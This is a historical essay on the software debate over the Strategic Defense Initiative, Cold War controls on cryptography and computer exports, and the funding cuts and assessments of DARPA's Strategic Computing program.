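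In 1983 a panel under James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, studied whether a defense against ballistic missiles was possible. It expected the software to need about 10 million lines of code and accepted that computers would have to take some part in the decision to fire. To estimate the computing required, the panel sketched a system in which every sensor and weapon had information about the whole battle. It warned against designing the weapons first and adding the software afterward. The Eastport group later found that contractors had copied the sketch more closely than the panel intended and had ignored the warning.

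The panel was estimating the length of a program before anyone had designed it or built the weapons it was meant for. In April 1985 *Science* reported that the program could need up to 100 million error-free lines, in a passage reproduced in *Star Wars*, a book chapter on the duties of computer scientists. A Canadian magazine article also titled *Star Wars* (Rycroft, 1985) relayed Fletcher's estimate that debugging would take fifty million runs. At one run a minute, a single computer would need 95 years. More computers could shorten that, but programmers would still not know how Soviet decoys would behave.

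### The connection with Strategic Computing

Kahn first proposed Strategic Computing six months before Reagan's speech, so the critics who saw it as a front for missile defense were probably wrong. Still, DARPA's October 1983 plan gave missile defense as an extreme case in which people would have to rely almost completely on automated systems. Two years later, the Eastport group listed Strategic Computing among the programs it expected to provide faster computers for SDI. An Air Force officer quoted in *Harvest and Seedtime in C3I* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, June 1985) said that SDI pushed battle management "as far as you can push it," including in artificial intelligence. Jacky, who wrote against both programs at the time, describes them in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* as separate projects that ran side by side. They shared some technology and a hope that computers could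 take over urgent military decisions.

### Why Parnas thought nobody could trust the software

On June 28, 1985, the software engineer David Parnas resigned from the panel that became known as the Eastport group. He had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft and did not object to weapons research in general. He gave his reasons in eight short essays, published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas 1985).

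He began with the difference between software and other engineering. If a beam holds one ton and also holds two, it will almost certainly hold one and a half, because small changes in load cause small changes in stress. Engineers can therefore test a few cases and trust the ones in between. Software has an enormous number of possible states, and changing one digit can make it behave completely differently. Nobody can test every state, and engineers can infer little about one state from success in another.

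Programmers make software reliable by trial and error. They test it in realistic conditions, release it with some errors still in it, and fix those as users find them. Parnas mentioned programmers who traveled to Navy ships by helicopter, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. SDI would rule out most of this:

- Programmers would not know how enemy missiles and decoys behaved, and the enemy could change them on the day of the attack.
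- The attack might destroy any part of the computer network.
- No test could reproduce a full attack.
- The war would be over too quickly for anyone to correct the program.
- The computers would have strict deadlines but an unpredictable amount of work.
- The program would be the largest ever written, and would connect many weapons and sensors that engineers kept changing.

Parnas concluded that the United States could never justify confidence in the system. The software might work, but nobody could know that beforehand.

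David Parnas did not expect AI to help with missile defense. Some AI programs impressed him, but they worked because their programmers had studied one problem carefully, and he saw no general method in them that would carry over. He considered expert systems and other rule-based programs dangerous, because programmers add a rule whenever the old ones fail, until nobody can predict how the program will behave. He had read that the best-known success, Digital Equipment's program for configuring computers, had become a "maintenance nightmare." Missile defense also lacked experts to supply the rules, since nobody could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight.

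Supporters of automatic programming hoped that a computer could write the software from a description of what the software should do. Parnas replied that people had used the term since the 1940s for each new language that spared programmers some detail. Somebody would still have to write an accurate description, and for SDI nobody had the necessary information. He made the same objection to mathematical proofs of correctness. A proof can show that a program matches its description, but not that the description matches the enemy's missiles. The proofs he had seen were for programs of fewer than 500 lines.

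Parnas wrote that he could not build the system even with unlimited resources, and that he did not expect twenty years of research to change this. Machine-learning models can now write working programs from descriptions in ordinary English, which goes well beyond the automatic programming he dismissed. But to write the software for this system, they would still need an accurate description of an attack that nobody has seen.

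### The Eastport group's looser design

The remaining panel members met for 17 days in the summer of 1985 and reported in December. They concluded that technology available within several years could provide the software, if SDI chose the right overall design. They agreed with Parnas that a program of this size would contain errors, and they expected no breakthrough to prevent those errors. Like Parnas, they were not counting on machine intelligence, and they warned against treating AI, automatic programming or proofs as a "magic bullet."

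The group proposed simplifying the software by dividing the defense into small battle groups of nearby satellites. Satellites within a battle group might exchange detailed measurements a hundred times a second but would send only a summary up the chain of command, about once a second. Each battle group would choose its own targets once commanders had authorized it to fire. If one battle group failed, the others could continue.

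Two groups might then shoot at the same missile. The panel's early simulations suggested that this would take only about 20 percent more shots than perfect coordination. To achieve that figure, satellites must choose targets considerably better than at random, perhaps by each taking the nearest missile. If 100 weapons each pick one of 100 missiles at random and never miss, about 37 missiles escape the first round because others draw two or more shots. If the defense keeps firing one shot for each survivor, again at random, it needs about 58 percent more shots than with perfect coordination.

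That seems achievable in the boost phase. The Office of Technology Assessment later noted that satellites in SDI's first version would be so far apart that few missiles would be within range of more than one. But the extra shots would be expensive. A weapon with a range of 2,000 kilometers covers about 2.5 percent of the earth's surface. If the enemy launched all its missiles from one place, each shot at them would require about forty weapons in orbit.

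The looser design was also supposed to solve the testing problem. The panel compared the design with nuclear missiles, which nobody has tested in a full-scale war either. If a missile hits its target in 16 of 20 test flights, planners can expect about 80 percent of the force to hit their targets, because a fault in one missile does not usually affect another. If battle groups were equally independent, engineers could test one and estimate how all of them would perform.

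This argument is weaker, because independent groups can still make the same mistake. A decoy that fools one program will fool every copy of it. The panel suggested buying different software from different companies, but it also wanted research into how often separate programmers make the same errors. Even different programs would fail together if they all relied on the same wrong intelligence about decoys. The panel also conceded that one useful form of coordination, dividing up targets while they coasted through space, would be hard to test directly and would have to rely on simulation. It answered Parnas well on the size of the program and on damage to the network, but poorly on an enemy whose behavior nobody could predict.

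Parnas had complained that every member of the panel stood to profit if SDI continued, and the panel did recommend a good deal of new computing research. But it told its sponsor that none of the contractors' designs it had seen dealt adequately with the software.

### Other defenders, and how good a defense had to be

The AI pioneer John McCarthy drafted a reply to Parnas, *Computing for SDI*, in July 1985. He argued that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. That is true, but Parnas had not claimed otherwise. He had said that nobody had a practical way to verify such a program, or a trustworthy description to check it against.

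Defenders also cited the telephone network as an enormous system that worked. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) replied that the network had become dependable only after long use and many corrections. SDI officials had a better precedent in the Minuteman nuclear missile and the Navy's Aegis ship defense, which the military had deployed without complete tests. But OTA considered Aegis too different from a nationwide defense to be a model. It saw a significant probability that a nationwide defense would suffer a "catastrophic failure", defined as a loss of at least 90 percent of performance, in its first real battle. Parnas and Charles Seitz, a leading member of the Eastport group, had both served on OTA's advisory panel. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* disputed OTA's finding and, like the Eastport group, recommended decentralization to simplify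 the software.

Much of this disagreement was about what the defense was for. Parnas took Reagan's goal of making nuclear missiles obsolete literally. To meet it, the country would need enough confidence in the defense to stop relying on the threat of retaliation, and by that standard his argument is very strong. By 1987 SDI officials were proposing a first version that would mainly make Soviet planners less sure of destroying particular targets. An unreliable defense could still do that, since the Soviet Union could not be certain that it would fail. But the public had heard a promise of protection, and a system that only complicated an enemy's plans would provide much less than that.

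### Objections to letting machines decide

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility agreed with Parnas that nobody could debug the software. In 1985 it held a debate at MIT in which Parnas and Seitz spoke. The group also argued that any computer system, including an AI system, may act inappropriately in a situation its designers did not foresee. It considered this limitation permanent and opposed using computers to make decisions with potentially devastating consequences.

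The American early warning system had mistakenly reported incoming Soviet missiles on several occasions, according to Borning (1987). People had time to discover those errors, but a defense that had to hit missiles within minutes of launch would leave them very little time to do so.

The Eastport group answered that its designs kept humans in control, because each battle group would need permission to fire. It also noted that none of the proposed space weapons could cause damage on the ground, so a false alarm would not by itself kill anyone there. This makes an automated shield less dangerous than automated retaliation, but it could still be dangerous in a crisis. The same weapons could destroy satellites, and the Soviet Union might interpret a mistaken shot as the start of an attack. Requiring human permission would also provide little control if commanders had to grant it before they knew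 what was happening.

Some academics refused to support SDI even though it was offering them money. Late in 1985 an assistant professor at Berkeley circulated the *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*, a petition that called the program "technically dubious and politically unwise." Its signers had little to gain financially from either judgment.

### Changes to the program

The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization accepted much of the Eastport group's diagnosis. In a February 1986 memorandum it agreed that battle management might be the "long pole in the tent," the part most likely to delay everything else. The group had recommended developing the software and the weapons together, building several small prototypes and using many independent simulators. The organization's *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (April 1988) had separate sections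 on battle management and on a National Test Bed for simulations. The test bed was already under discussion when the group met, so it did not result from the debate alone.

Congress had meanwhile used the fiscal 1986 funding act to request its own study, with specific instructions to examine the software. The Office of Technology Assessment delivered a classified version in August 1987. The study found little evidence of significant progress on the new methods that experts thought were needed to write and safely test SDI's software.

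The effect of doubts about software on funding is harder to determine. SDI had received only a fraction of what the Fletcher panel considered necessary, but Congress also had reason to worry about the weapons, the total cost and the treaty that limited missile defenses. The doubts gave opponents another argument but did not stop the research.

### Later missile defenses

The United States never built the SDI system. The missile defenses it has built face much smaller attacks, and their operators can test them against real targets and correct them between battles.

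Even so, they have produced the kind of error Parnas described. On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer had been running for about 100 hours, and a tiny timekeeping error had grown until the system looked for the missile in the wrong place. Corrected software arrived the next day.

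The Missile Defense Agency now links sensors, weapons and commanders through software it has revised repeatedly, according to its *Command and Control, Battle Management, and Communications (C2BMC)*. In fiscal 2006 the agency corrected many errors in what the system displayed, the Pentagon's testers reported in *Command, Control, Battle Management, and Communications (C2BMC) System*. *The DoDs Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* reports that the Navy updated Aegis combat software at sea in 2024.

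These systems show that software can help to shoot down a missile, which Parnas had not denied. They became more reliable through the repeated testing and repair that he considered essential, and no country has used one against thousands of nuclear warheads arriving at once.

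## Controls on computing and cryptography, 1976–2000

While DARPA funded faster computers and programs that could reason, other officials tried to keep the Soviet Union from obtaining American computing technology. Most of their rules covered machines, but the first dispute to attract much public attention was over cryptography, a branch of mathematics.

### The NSA and academic cryptography

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. It had advanced cryptography largely to itself until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret while an eavesdropper hears everything they say. With very small numbers, it works like this:

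1. Ann and Ben openly agree on the numbers 3 and 17.
2. Ann secretly picks 6. She raises 3 to the sixth power, which gives 729, divides by 17 and announces the remainder, 15.
3. Ben secretly picks 7, does the same and announces 11.
4. Ann raises Ben's 11 to the sixth power, and Ben raises Ann's 15 to the seventh. After dividing by 17, both have a remainder of 8, which they can use as the key to a code.

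The eavesdropper has heard 3, 17, 15 and 11, but not the key. Working out the key is easy with numbers this small, but no computer of the time could do it with numbers hundreds of digits long. Any foreign government could learn cryptographic methods like this from a journal, so the NSA could keep new ones from rivals only by influencing what researchers published.

In 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that cryptography papers at its coming symposium might violate arms export law. The institute went ahead with the symposium, but professors presented some of their graduate students' papers to secure their universities' legal backing. According to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), NSA director Bobby Inman, who later ran the research consortium MCC, denied that the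 agency had tried to suppress the work.

The government used its powers over patents to restrict encryption. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, to keep his encryption device secret or risk a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It gave no reason and no end date. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. The government lifted both orders the same year after public protests, Davida's within about two months.

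Inman (1979) then warned publicly, in *The NSA Perspective on Telecommunications Protection in the Nongovernmental Sector*, that unrestrained discussion of cryptology could seriously damage the NSA's ability to intercept foreign messages and protect American secrets. The agency believed that some foreign governments were unknowingly using weak codes, and that published research would alert them and supply better ones. It also feared for American codes, because some of its equipment dated from soon after the Second World War. But American businesses needed good codes too, and Wallerstein pointed out that too much secrecy could leave them open to sabotage by foreign agents.

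The NSA also intervened in research grants. In the summer of 1980 Inman told the National Science Foundation that publishing the likely results of two proposals would seriously harm national security. The proposals came from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of RSA, the best-known public-key encryption system. The NSA suggested that they apply to it for funding instead. The foundation funded both men anyway, but Adleman's grant required him to withhold for up to sixty days any results that might need classification, while officials reviewed them. MIT objected to the same terms for Rivest, who got his grant more than a year after the NSA's letter.

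### Voluntary review and its limits

In 1981 a committee of mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators, together with the NSA's general counsel, proposed a compromise in which authors would send their papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency could ask for changes or delays, and an author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, but nobody had to send in a paper or follow the agency's requests. The committee had considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the NSA needed. Davida, who was on the committee, dissented because he feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

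By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, settling both cases with the authors. Most of the research may have been harmless, or researchers may not have submitted the most sensitive papers. The agency worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, though Diffie and Hellman had already published one. Voluntary review also depended on conditions that few other fields shared. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the work well enough to identify dangerous papers.

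The NSA reasonably believed that good codes would make its work harder, but its efforts to restrict publication kept very little from rivals. The known harm was also small: the efforts frightened some graduate students, silenced four inventors for a few months and delayed a grant.

### The export fight of the 1990s

The government had more control over products. American law treated encryption as a munition, so companies needed a license to sell it abroad. By the early 1990s they could easily get one for ordinary software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found one such key in eight days by trying possibilities on idle workstations. Each added bit doubles the work, so the same computers would have needed more than a thousand years for a 56-bit key, the length used in the government's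 own encryption standard.

In April 1993 the White House proposed a compromise, which ACM (1994) describes as a voluntary program to make telephone calls more private while meeting the needs of law enforcement. The Clipper chip would scramble calls with a strong code, but two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and could combine the halves if police had legal authority to listen. Few people wanted the chip, and foreign customers had particularly little reason to buy a telephone whose calls American officials could decode.

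The restrictions became harder to defend as strong encryption spread abroad and online shops came to need it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, also won rulings in federal court that his code was protected speech. In January 2000 the government began letting companies export mass-market encryption with keys of any length to all but a few countries, after a single technical review.

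These controls probably had more effect than the NSA's earlier pressure on researchers. For several years, foreign users of American web browsers usually got the version with weaker encryption, which may have left a good deal of their traffic readable. How much the NSA learned from it is secret. American software companies lost sales to foreign competitors that could offer longer keys, and the weaker encryption also made their foreign customers easier for criminals to spy on.

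### The Corson report and open research

Cryptography was a small part of a wider argument over American science. In 1976 a Defense Science Board panel led by J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments urged the Pentagon to worry less about finished products and more about the knowledge needed to design and make them. This advice raised the question of whether universities should keep such knowledge from foreigners.

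The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation paid for a National Academy of Sciences study of the question, which a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, completed in 1982. The panel found that the Soviet Union had acquired a significant amount of American technology but universities and open research had contributed little of it. It also warned that "security through secrecy" would discourage research and eventually weaken the country, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Academic scientists had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the Reagan administration accepted it too, even though it wanted tighter controls on technology and had its own intelligence reports.

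In September 1985 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, which declared that fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible." It defined fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as opposed to industrial development and production. If an agency thought that university research it was funding needed protection, it had to classify the work, preferably before awarding the money, and could not restrict who heard about research it left unclassified.

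Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* welcomed the directive as a milestone after nine years of debate. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, found a loophole in it. The directive allowed restrictions "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes," which include export laws. It still gave universities a strong argument against the kind of informal pressure cryptographers had faced. It would also have covered most of the university research in Strategic Computing, so the government was funding machine intelligence for military advantage while leaving much of the underlying science open to everyone.

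### Western limits on selling computers

Officials found it easier to agree on restricting hardware. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. Until the mid-1980s its members controlled nearly every computer sale to communist countries, though how strictly they did so varied with political relations. The Ford administration let Control Data Corporation sell large computers to the Soviet oil and gas industries, while the Carter and Reagan administrations canceled several such sales, partly because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

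In the 1960s the CIA thought Soviet artificial intelligence research was about as advanced as American research. By 1982 it expected the Soviets to seek Western computer designs, software and entire microchip manufacturing processes, legally and illegally, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Senator William Proxmire, whom Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow’s Technology Parasites* called "hardly an alarmist," complained that the United States was spending tens of billions of dollars on technologies that the Soviets got for almost nothing.

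A CoCom agreement that took effect in January 1985 sorted computers by how much data they could process. Each country could approve sales of machines that handled 5 million to 15 million bits a second. Sales of machines that handled 28 million to 48 million needed a 30-day review by the other members, and sales of faster machines needed the approval of all fifteen. Mann (1985), in *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*, reported that American officials disagreed about what they had signed. The Pentagon called 48 million a "red line," while Commerce Department officials said CoCom had explicitly rejected the idea. American manufacturers complained that they were losing business because their government read the rules more strictly than its allies did.

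The same month, the Commerce Department cleared the first personal computers for export, including IBM's PC-XT. Factories around the world were making millions of them, and nobody could track where they all went. In 1989 Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher cleared more powerful models over the Pentagon's objections (Physics Today, 1989). The Pentagon had claimed that one model of graphics workstation could, with the right software, help design nuclear weapons. That may well have been true, but American scientists had designed the first nuclear weapons with slide rules.

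### AI on the control lists

The Pentagon first drew up its list of militarily critical technologies in 1980 and made it public in November 1984. The list included "artificial intelligence technology," according to Halloran (1984), in *U.S. Lists Technology Export Curbs*. DARPA's scout vehicle did not make its first public drive until six months later, so officials had included AI more because of what they expected from it than because of anything it had done for the military.

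The list had no legal force of its own, although newspapers called it a ban. Betac, a Pentagon contractor, described it as a basis for reviewing export licenses and for proposing new controls to CoCom. An international control list of the 1990s did include expert systems, but only those that had time-dependent rules and built-in ways of handling the timing. A program may need such rules to track missiles, but generally not to evaluate bank loans.

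Such listings could not keep the Soviet Union from building ordinary expert systems, because European researchers had developed Prolog and AI researchers everywhere published their methods. The listings were also useless against Japan, the rival that most worried Congress in this field, since Japan belonged to CoCom.

### Supercomputers and the rising threshold

The United States needed Japan's help to control supercomputer exports. American companies had been almost the only makers of these machines, but Japanese companies began to compete with them in the early 1980s. In 1984 the two governments agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries. They later defined a supercomputer as any machine above a set speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporting one required special permission and often safeguards, such as round-the-clock surveillance or checks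 on what the buyer was running.

The table's earlier figures come from *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) and its later ones from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). Figures before 1991 are in millions of arithmetic operations per second, a roughly equivalent measure.

| Year | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 100 | Informal, under the agreement with Japan |
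| 1988 | 160 | Proposed |
| 1990 | 100, 150 and 300 | Proposed, with stricter safeguards at higher speeds |
| 1991 | 195 | Agreed with Japan |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Agreed with Japan |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for others | For Russia, China, India, Pakistan and some others |
| 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for others | Same group |
| 2000 | 28,000 | Same group, all buyers |
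| 2001 | 85,000 | Same group |
| 2002 | 190,000 | Same group |

The threshold rose from 195 MTOPS in June 1991 to 190,000 in January 2002, doubling on average about every 13 months. The 1988 proposal would have set the limit at the peak speed of the Cray-1, which was already twelve years old. In 1993 an employee of Silicon Graphics, which had grown out of a chip made through MOSIS, challenged President Clinton to raise the limit because her company's workstations had passed it. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, about 30 to 60 times the 1991 threshold.

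Goodman and colleagues, whose study the Commerce and Defense departments sponsored, proposed a way to choose the threshold. It should be no lower than the speed of machines so small, numerous and widely sold that no government could control them, which they put at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. It should be no higher than the speed at which important military uses began. They found one group of uses, mostly in weapons design, starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and another, including battlefield surveillance, at about 10,000. A threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 would therefore have worked in 1995. But they expected the lower limit to reach 7,500 by 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000, so both groups of uses would soon be possible on machines that anyone could buy.

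Buyers could also connect smaller computers to exceed the limit. According to GAO's *Export Controls*, a report by Congress's auditors, people had already linked uncontrolled machines to reach 70,000 MTOPS by 2000, when the limit was 28,000. The report called the control system ineffective. When President George W. Bush raised the limit to 190,000, GAO (2002) found that his administration had mainly shown that such machines were widely available and had not fully addressed the security questions the law required it to answer. By then the threshold was following the market and was a poor guide to which computers were dangerous.

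The total cost to American companies is unclear. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*, a critique of the whole system, put the share of American industrial exports that needed licenses at about 40 percent. Raising the limits removed much of the paperwork for computers. The government issued 395 computer export licenses in fiscal 1995 and 42 in fiscal 1997, according to an earlier GAO report, also titled *Export Controls*. But companies had to do more of the checking themselves, and their reports to the government were incomplete.

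### Whether the controls slowed the Soviet bloc

The case that export controls worked is strongest for supercomputers. Only a few companies made them, and they sold so few that officials could track each one. Goodman and colleagues found few examples of communist countries secretly acquiring and using such machines during the Cold War. Their judgment that the policy had worked "beyond reasonable expectations" carries some weight because they were much less hopeful about its future, a view that defenders of export controls were unlikely to welcome.

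Russian behavior after the Cold War also suggests that Western computers had been hard to replace. In the 1990s the United States refused to let Russia buy computers for nuclear work, and Russia reportedly evaded the rules to install 16 IBM computers at Arzamas-16, its nuclear weapons laboratory. After two years of negotiations, Russia agreed to move them to a commercial center nearby. A laboratory with good computers of its own would have had less reason to take the risk. Yet Soviet scientists had designed their hydrogen bomb at the same laboratory decades earlier without Western computers.

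McLoughlin and Fergusson also cite the poor state of technology in the Soviet bloc after its collapse as evidence of CoCom's effect. This is weaker evidence, because the Soviet Union had many other handicaps of its own making, such as ministries that would not share their computers with one another. The controls also did not stop everything. Supporters of tighter rules, including the Heritage Foundation in *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest*, argued that Western equipment had helped build the Soviet microchip industry. If they were right, the controls had serious gaps in one of the areas that mattered most.

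The controls probably kept the fastest computers from Soviet weapons designers for much of the Cold War and made other Western equipment take longer and cost more to get. No one can say how many years this delayed the Soviet military without knowing what Soviet industry would have done with free access to Western machines.

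## Cuts, reassessment and low expectations, 1987–2015

DARPA spent just over $1 billion on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993, according to accounts that Roland and Shiman obtained through a freedom of information request. In its first five years, the program received about a quarter less than its planners had estimated.

### Five years of short budgets

Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars. The last column is the National Research Council's total for federal AI funding with Strategic Computing, minus its total without the program.

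| Fiscal year | 1983 plan | Roland and Shiman | National Research Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 50 | | 49 |
| 1985 | 95 | 68 | 63 |
| 1986 | 150 | 116 | 116 |
| 1987 | 150 | 102 | 92 |
| 1988 | 150 | 132 | 115 |

The 1986 figure includes $12 million that Congress reserved for a computing center at Syracuse University. By 1990 the annual budget was below $100 million. Even so, the program must have received more than half of its billion dollars after 1988, the last year DARPA published an annual report on it.

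Most of the gap in 1985 arose because DARPA's work on gallium arsenide chips, which resist radiation better than silicon ones, moved to the Strategic Defense Initiative along with its funding.

The 1986 gap was slightly larger, and the federal deficit caused most of it. Congress had already cut DARPA's budget when, in December 1985, Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which imposed automatic spending cuts. Reagan exempted missile defense and military personnel, so other defense programs lost more. DARPA's technical offices lost $121 million, and the agency's leaders chose to take 62 percent of that from the two offices that ran most of DARPA's computing research.

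During 1986 the budget for parallel computers fell from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million. The AI budget fell only from $21.5 million to $19.8 million and then recovered, so these cuts were not a judgment against AI.

Changes of leadership also hurt Strategic Computing. After Robert Cooper left in 1985, his temporary successor, James Tegnalia, held back computing money and favored weapons. The next director, Robert Duncan, preferred a plane that would fly into the stratosphere. It received $100 million in 1987, about as much as all of Strategic Computing. Saul Amarel, an AI researcher who had taken over the computing office after being promised $192 million, spent much of his two years there defending its budget.

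Missed targets explain the quiet disappearance of DARPA's Strategic Computing program better than they explain its early shortfall, because they are harder to find in the early figures. The program had its best year in 1988, when DARPA canceled the Autonomous Land Vehicle. By then Congress was asking for products, and DARPA's managers worried about how to account for a program with no obvious end.

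### Jack Schwartz waits for the wave

Jack Schwartz, the New York University mathematician who succeeded Amarel in 1987, doubted AI. He compared DARPA's usual approach to a swimmer who picks a destination and struggles toward it against the current. He preferred to be a surfer, who watches for a good wave and rides it. An IBM official had told him that the company spent a billion dollars a year just to keep up with Japanese mainframes, and he thought DARPA's budget was too small to change the direction of such an industry.

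Schwartz believed that machine intelligence was possible, but that computers were too slow and, more importantly, that researchers lacked the necessary ideas, which money could not supply. He compared the effort to rowing to the moon, which is impossible however many people row.

He cut his office's spending on AI and robotics from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Funding for expert systems, which had been rising each year, fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million by 1990. He ended the land vehicle project but raised the budgets for speech recognition and for Carnegie Mellon's Navlab. He kept the Army's battle-planning software, which the Army liked and was about to take over. He started new work on machine learning and on neural networks, which learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units.

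Researchers at Carnegie Mellon gave Schwartz a half-hour briefing on three years of measured progress in speech, driving and language. He replied that he "didn't see any new ideas." The researchers found this absurd, but he had a point, because a program can score better just by running on a faster computer. His decisions were less severe than his manner, since two of the projects in the briefing ended up with more money.

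Robert Simpson, one of DARPA's AI managers, answered with a list of more than eighty AI systems that were working or in prototype. He also said that the price of one bomber would pay for a decade of AI research. Craig Fields, who became DARPA's director in 1989, had pressed Schwartz for deeper cuts but later restored much of the basic AI budget for 1991. Schwartz's successor, Barry Boehm, restored more after leading AI researchers came to see him. The deepest cuts lasted about three years.

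Schwartz was right about expert systems. But his strategy of backing technologies that were already advancing depended on others to develop them first. Parallel computing, which he chose to back, had grown partly because DARPA had spent years paying for machines that industry doubted would work.

### From machine intelligence to grand challenges

Stephen Squires, who ran the parallel computer program, wanted a machine that could perform a trillion operations a second. In 1989 he drafted a plan for a second phase of Strategic Computing. It no longer gave machine intelligence its own layer in the program's pyramid and instead treated it as a kind of software. DARPA never released the plan.

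A larger program replaced it. In September 1989 the White House science office proposed that several federal agencies jointly develop "high performance computing," meaning faster computers, better software and a national research network. To justify the faster computers, the office listed "grand challenges" such as predicting the climate, designing drugs and understanding nuclear fusion.

These problems suited the machines DARPA already had. A weather program can divide the atmosphere into boxes and give each processor a few of them. The processors all do similar arithmetic and exchange results with their neighbors. Programs that reason from rules were much harder to divide. Roland and Shiman conclude that Squires looked for tasks to match his computers.

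When officials shifted their goal from machine intelligence to high performance computing, supporters still pointed to Japan as the rival. They warned that it might capture the supercomputer market, much as Cooper had warned about Japanese reasoning machines. President George H. W. Bush's advisers disliked government help for particular industries and resisted the program at first, but Bush signed it into law in December 1991. His budget request that year included $638 million for it across all agencies, several times the most Strategic Computing had received in any year.

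Strategic Computing ended on June 30, 1993. Roland and Shiman write that "only the accountants noticed." Squires lost his job that August, after congressional auditors criticized DARPA for neglecting software and buying mainly from two manufacturers.

### Rival verdicts

Roland and Shiman conclude that the program failed to reach machine intelligence because its parts never connected. They still think it probably spent its money more effectively than most government research. By some estimates, about 85 percent of DARPA's projects fail, so this failure was not scandalous. They object more to the silence afterward and want Congress to require a public review of any research project this large.

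Most of the program's veterans told the historians that it had made a historic contribution to computing. Some blamed the budget cuts for its failure to achieve more. The cuts plausibly held back parallel computing, since they left researchers with fewer machines to write software for. They are a poor explanation for expert systems, which had fallen short before Schwartz reduced their budget.

The writer Gwern argues in the review *ARPA and SCI* that SCI's goals came too early. In this view, managers' quarrels mattered little because no reorganization could have made a robot see with the methods and computers of the 1980s. The best evidence is that the promised computers later arrived and expert systems gained almost nothing from them. This also limits how much timing can explain. Vision needed a different method as well as time, and expert systems of the kind DARPA planned might never have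 worked.

Reviewers of Roland and Shiman's book disagreed as well. John Alic, in *Computer technology* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003), called it misleading to label the program a failure, since military systems can take 15 or 20 years to reach the field. But he saw few civilian products so far, and noted that 90 percent of the computers made by Thinking Machines had gone to federal agencies or defense contractors. Jonathan Bowen, a computing professor, thought the program had failed overall. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* (Times Higher Education, 2004), he wondered what spending the money on networking might have achieved. Tim Berners-Lee had created the World Wide Web in the same years with almost no financial support.

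### The logistics program that paid for everything

Defenders of DARPA's AI spending often cite DART, a program that helped the military plan the movement of troops and equipment. Planners had to work out which ships and aircraft were available, how to load them and where delays would occur. Steve Cross, the DARPA manager in charge, compared the planners to "monks transcribing manuscripts by candlelight." DART cut the work from days or weeks to hours and let planners compare several plans.

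The claim about DART's value has grown as it has been repeated. Roland and Shiman report a view that DART's help in the 1991 Gulf War justified everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI. A US Commerce Department report from the 1990s credited it with repaying thirty years of government-wide AI research. A 2002 article by Hedberg, quoted by Gwern, says that it repaid thirty years of DARPA's investment in AI within a few months. Hedberg attributes this to Victor Reis, DARPA's director at the time, whose agency stood to gain from the claim.

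The usual retellings include no calculation, but the National Research Council's figures suggest how large the savings would have to be. DARPA spent about $735 million on AI in fiscal 1984–1988 alone, including all of Strategic Computing and its hardware. Faster planning could not save that much in wages, since a thousand planners earning $60,000 a year cost $20 million over four months. Almost all of the savings would have to come from flights and voyages that better plans made unnecessary, or from the value of being ready to fight sooner.

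The dates are also hard to reconcile. Roland and Shiman write that the military used DART in 1990 to move the Army's VII Corps from Germany to the Gulf. According to the encyclopedia article *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool*, its developers showed officers an early version that July, but formally proposed the project only in November and delivered a working prototype as the war began in January 1991. The corps was already on its way by then. DART was probably a real success, and cheap by military standards, but an official's boast that it paid for decades of AI research is not an established result.

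### AI under other names

After 1990, DARPA paid for a good deal of AI without calling it that. In 1995 about $60 million went to a program named Intelligent Systems and Software. Another program, meant to make searches of large military databases a hundred times faster, also supported AI research. But the basic research budget that covered speech, language and machine learning fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

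Companies also hid AI inside larger products. American patents related to AI rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, a period many people remember as an AI winter. Looser rules on patenting software explain part of the increase.

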